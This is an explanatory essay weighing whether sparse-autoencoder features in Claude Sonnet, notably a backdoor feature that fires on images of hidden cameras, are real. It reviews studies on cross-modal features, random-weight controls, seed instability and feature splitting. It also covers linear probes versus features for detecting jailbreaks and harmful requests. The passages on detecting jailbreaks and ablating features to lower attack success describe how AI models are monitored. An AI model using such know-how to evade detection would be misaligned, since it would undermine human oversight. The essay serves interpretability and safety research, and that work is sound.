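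Anthropic trained its dictionaries only on text. If Sonnet has a separate direction for pictured hidden cameras, the dictionaries could not have learned it from pictures, and such an image could register only through text features that overlap with that direction. Training on text alone makes the transfer to images more impressive, but it may also make Sonnet's representations of pictures and words look more unified than they are.

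In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained autoencoders on the residual stream of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model from Alibaba, using both image and text tokens. For each feature, one model described the image patches that activated it. A second model summarised those descriptions, separately summarised the words that activated the feature, and judged whether the two summaries agreed.

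The researchers compared an ordinary autoencoder with a "structured" one. The structured version groups neighbouring patches that the model treats as related, such as those covering a hat. Its training then penalises a feature for firing across several groups and encourages the patches within a group to share features. In the table, "both" is the share of describable features that had a summary for images and another for text, and "agree" is the share of those whose summaries were consistent:

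| Layer | Ordinary: both | Ordinary: agree | Structured: both | Structured: agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2% | 29.4% | 72.1% | 33.7% |
| 10 | 77.0% | 32.7% | 48.2% | 36.6% |
| 15 | 68.1% | 32.2% | 40.4% | 34.8% |
| 20 | 65.6% | 30.8% | 54.9% | 31.9% |

The structured method raised agreement by 1.1 to 4.3 percentage points. It also left fewer features with summaries in both modalities, so the share of describable features that were consistent across modalities mostly fell. Multiplying the columns for layer 10 puts that share at about 25% for the ordinary autoencoder and 18% for the structured one. The method seems to remove inconsistent cross-modal features more than it adds consistent ones.

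Agreement was strikingly low under both methods. About two-thirds of the features that responded to both pictures and words appeared to mean different things in each. One feature in the structured dictionary responded to pug dogs in pictures and to the word "umpire" in text. Some of the disagreement may come from errors by the models that wrote and compared the summaries, but Liao and colleagues also found clear matches, including a feature that responded to dogs in both pictures and text. Judging by Anthropic's example images, the backdoor feature seems much closer to this dog feature than to the umpire feature. Still, the umpire feature shows why a feature label based on text needs to be checked separately on images.

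### From objects to analogies

These studies make it quite plausible that a text-trained dictionary would detect real content in Sonnet's image activations. The support is strongest for concrete things such as cats, dogs and eyes. But alignment varied with the model and the layer, and Kravets and colleagues had to train for it in LLaMA.

There is much less evidence about abstract concepts. Kravets and colleagues added a text feature for danger to the image patches showing a dog, and the model changed its answer about whether the dog was safe to approach. They give one example each for danger, sadness and sleep. These experiments test only how adding a feature affects the answer. They do not report whether the danger feature activates on pictures of dangerous things without being added.

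*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these studies to the security theme. The researchers looked for features associated with unsafe requests in PaliGemma 2, a vision-language model from Google, using requests whose harmful intent is clear only from the text and image together. Removing a feature linked to privacy violations reduced the rate of successful attacks in that category by 26 percentage points and had almost no effect on the model's answers to ordinary questions about images. But the researchers had first retrained the text autoencoders on the vision-language model's activations, and they chose features whose directions had changed a lot during retraining. They also removed each feature only from the text tokens. The result shows that a model can have useful features for abstract harms involving images,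 but it does not show that a dictionary trained only on text would find them.

None of these experiments tested whether a model connects images and text through an abstract property, as the backdoor feature seems to require. A photograph of a dog and the word "dog" refer to the same animal, and captions often pair them, but few captions would describe a camera hidden in a clock as a backdoor. To connect the camera with a backdoor in a program, a model has to represent something they have in common, such as a concealed means of access. A model could use the same directions for pictures and words for every object it can name without making this connection.

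## The dispute over whether such features are real

People who disagree about whether these features are real often mean different things by the word. They may mean that a feature tracks a concept, activating when the concept is present and staying mostly inactive otherwise. They may mean that the model uses the feature, so that its strength changes what the model computes next. Or they may mean that the feature is a natural unit of the model's processing, not just the product of one of many workable ways to divide up its activations. A feature can be real in one of these senses but not another. Similarly, a car's temperature gauge tracks the engine's heat without affecting it, and postcodes affect where letters go even though their boundaries could have been drawn differently.

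The image result is mainly evidence that the two security features track unsafe code and backdoors. It is weak evidence that the model uses the features, because Anthropic steered them only on text. It is even weaker evidence that they are natural units of the model's computation, because many slightly different directions could overlap with the same pictures. In the abstract of the version they released in May 2026, Templeton and colleagues repeat that the features generalize to images, but they also say that they lack rigorous methods for judging whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. They describe the autoencoder's training loss as only a proxy for what they care about.

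### The favourable reading

Templeton and colleagues treat the response to images as an encouraging sign that interpretability could be used to check a model's safety, and perhaps to support a formal argument that a model is safe to deploy. They also warn against inferring too much, saying that they found many features that might plausibly help with safety but did not show that any of them does.

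Olah went further on the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024, calling a device with a hidden camera "the physical version of a backdoor" and saying the example shows how abstract the model's concepts are. His account also makes the unsafe-code feature look less abstract than the backdoor feature. He says the text that activated it most strongly included commands that disable SSL, which secures web connections. Clicking past a certificate warning, as in the images he described, overrides the same protection, so the feature could connect the two without any broad concept of security.

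Beckmann and Queloz (2025) make the philosophical case for taking such features seriously in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They start from the view that understanding means grasping connections, and argue that a feature performs part of a concept's function when it unites different appearances of the same thing. Their examples are Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature, which responds to indirect descriptions of the bridge, its name in several languages and photographs, and the transit feature, which responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes.

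Beckmann and Queloz accept that correlation is not enough, since any system that predicts text well will contain internal quantities that correlate with things in the world. Drawing on other philosophers, they also require that the feature play a causal role in the model's behaviour and that the model's use of it explain the model's success. They cite steering as evidence. When the bridge feature was clamped to ten times its maximum, Claude said it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

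That shows that the feature can drive behaviour, but a chatbot that claims to be a bridge is not doing its task well. A test in which Templeton and colleagues switched features off fits the requirement better. Claude had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five features with the most effect on the correct answer, Sacramento, were those for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it links features to a correct answer. There is no comparable result for the unsafe-code or backdoor feature.

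Beckmann and Queloz discuss a further condition, that a concept can be applied wrongly. On one account, training gives an internal state the function of representing something, and activating it for anything else is an error. This makes the backdoor feature's response to images of hidden cameras hard to interpret. The response is correct if the feature's function is to represent concealed access of any kind, but if its function is to represent backdoors in software, the response is a mistake, though it looks insightful to people. More images could show how broadly the feature responds, but to determine which responses are errors, researchers would need to know what Claude does with the feature once it is active.

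### Untrained models and random directions

Sceptics have asked whether the usual tests would give good results even when there is nothing meaningful to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description and then used it to judge whether highlighted words activated the feature.

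In many settings, the random models scored about as well as the trained ones, particularly at larger sizes. The test could still give low scores, since they fell to near chance when the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. Evidently, a random network that represents each word consistently preserves enough of the structure of text to produce features that are easy to describe. A high average score therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned.

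However, features in the random models tended to fire on only one or a few tokens, while those in the trained models covered a wider range of tokens in deeper layers, as one would expect if they were becoming more abstract. Heap and colleagues conclude that the standard scores miss abstractness, not that trained models lack abstract features.

A model with random weights is very unlikely to reproduce the image result. Its weights encode nothing about hidden cameras or backdoors, so there is no reason for a photograph of one and a sentence about the other to end up along the same direction. Some text features would still fire on some pictures, just as some of Sonnet's features fire on almost any picture. But the pictures that most activated a given feature should look arbitrary, rather than including cameras, audio recorders and keylogger advertisements together. The image result is therefore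 a strong reason to think that the backdoor feature reflects something Claude learned, even if only how to read the words in an advertisement. Heap and colleagues worked only with text, so the prediction about random models remains untested.

A control that keeps the trained model and randomises the dictionary is harder to dismiss. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran this control mainly on Gemma 2 2B. In one version, they fixed each feature's direction at random and let the encoder learn when the feature should fire. In a looser version, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In a third, they fixed the encoder and trained the decoder.

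These dictionaries scored about as well as fully trained ones. In the main comparison, they scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained dictionaries. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when a single feature had to detect a concept such as the sentiment of a review, and 0.73 against 0.72 when the researchers used features to change one fact about a city without changing others.

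The looser version is less random than it sounds, because its directions still have a lot of room to learn. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can also reach a cosine of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point, while two random directions in Gemma's residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02. With the directions completely fixed, the dictionaries explained 58% of the variance in one comparison, against 85% for a fully trained one, and were noticeably worse at editing facts. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method.

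If Anthropic trained a near-random dictionary on Sonnet, it might well contain a feature that responded to both backdoors and hidden cameras, because the link between the two, if there is one, comes from Claude rather than the dictionary. This result would not undermine the claim about Claude's activations, but it would count against the idea that the backdoor feature is a natural unit, since a direction chosen largely by chance would have responded to the same things.

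Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tried recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common, while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. None was the plain ReLU type that Anthropic used on Sonnet, so the percentages may not apply to Anthropic's autoencoders. But the results show that an autoencoder can explain at least 65% of the variance, as Anthropic's did, and still miss most of the features.

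### Different runs and different sizes

If features were natural units, training an autoencoder twice on the same model should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's initial weights. They matched the features from two runs as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For an autoencoder with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. Many of the unshared features still had clear meanings. One, from a smaller model, fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

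The implications for Sonnet are unclear. Paulo and Belrose found that plain ReLU autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty, the kind Anthropic used, were more consistent than newer designs. But they also found that larger dictionaries were less consistent, and the one containing the backdoor feature is about 250 times the size of their largest. Olah said on the podcast that dictionaries trained on two separate one-layer models contained analogous features, but those models were tiny.

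A later study is more reassuring about the differences between training runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and estimated how often each feature reappeared. Many returned in nearly every run, and a smaller group almost never did. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing the unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

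The unstable features mostly responded to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features. As a group, they occupied much the same region of the activation space from run to run, but the autoencoders seem to have divided that region differently each time. If Sonnet followed this pattern, a feature as abstract as the backdoor feature would probably be stable. Anthropic could test this by retraining the dictionary with a new seed and looking for a feature that fires on the same text and images.

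Changing the size of the dictionary also changes the features. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their 1M dictionary, two in the 4M dictionary and eleven more specific ones in the 34M dictionary, a pattern known as feature splitting. The larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features with no apparent counterpart in the smallest. All of these features may track something about San Francisco or earthquakes, but the method provides no way to decide whether the city should count as one unit or eleven.

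Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, studied this systematically, mostly in GPT-2. When they added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had lacked information. They also trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, to see whether features were made of simpler parts. A feature for Einstein broke down into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The sparsity penalty encourages such combinations because using one feature for Einstein is penalized less than using several general ones.

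The backdoor feature could be a combination too. Suppose that it consisted of equal parts concealment, access and software, so that each has a weight of 0.58, and that its bias was −3. These numbers are invented:

| Input | Concealment | Access | Software | Feature strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about a backdoor in a program | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.4 |
| Picture of a hidden camera | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1.0 |
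| Text about ordinary software | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The backdoor feature fires on a picture of a hidden camera, although the picture has nothing to do with software. Claude may represent something that hidden cameras and backdoors have in common without having a single concept that covers both. A larger dictionary might have a separate feature for hidden cameras, and the backdoor feature might then not fire on the same picture. Whether the backdoor feature fires on hidden cameras could therefore depend on the size of the dictionary, even if Claude stays the same.

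Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and picking whichever suits the task. That is sensible if features are tools, but it means giving up on finding one correct list of them.

### Practical tasks

Researchers at Google DeepMind asked whether their features were useful, rather than whether they were the true ones. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported trying to detect harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some requests included jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The researchers trained their detectors on about 4,000 examples and tested them on different datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks. Anthropic had hoped features would work well in a similar situation.

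The alternative to features was a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction in the activations from labelled examples. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. The best single feature could not fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on new examples. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

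The team paused its basic research on sparse autoencoders, citing this result and other disappointing ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that simple methods could match features at tasks such as spotting poor-quality data, though it did not rule out other uses. Smith and colleagues still consider features useful for investigating puzzling behaviour. For example, features had helped them notice that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, which a probe could have used to tell the prompts apart.

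Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment tested the wrong thing. He argued that even if an autoencoder split a model's activations perfectly into understandable concepts, a detector restricted to a few of them might not generalize better than an ordinary probe. A member of the Google team replied that the size of the gap still suggested that the autoencoder had failed to find the right concepts. Another commenter pointed out that the model's concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from the one behind the labels, so a feature could match the model's concept exactly and still perform worse than a probe trained on the human definition.

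The two sides disagree about how useful sparse autoencoders are as an approximate tool, but hardly anyone in the exchange defends features as natural units. Marks readily granted that sparse autoencoders do "fancy clustering" with a loose connection to the model's mechanisms, and Smith and colleagues doubt that a single set of true concepts exists.

The answer seems to depend partly on how many labelled examples are available. Templeton and colleagues also compared features with simple linear directions, but they calculated each direction from the few prompts they had used to find the corresponding feature. They could not interpret any of those directions, and most failed to steer Claude as intended. With thousands of labelled examples, Google's probes clearly outperformed features. Someone with a few thousand labelled photographs would probably do better to train a probe to detect hidden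 cameras. But that person would already have to be looking for hidden cameras, whereas Anthropic's researchers came across them by checking which images activated a feature for code.
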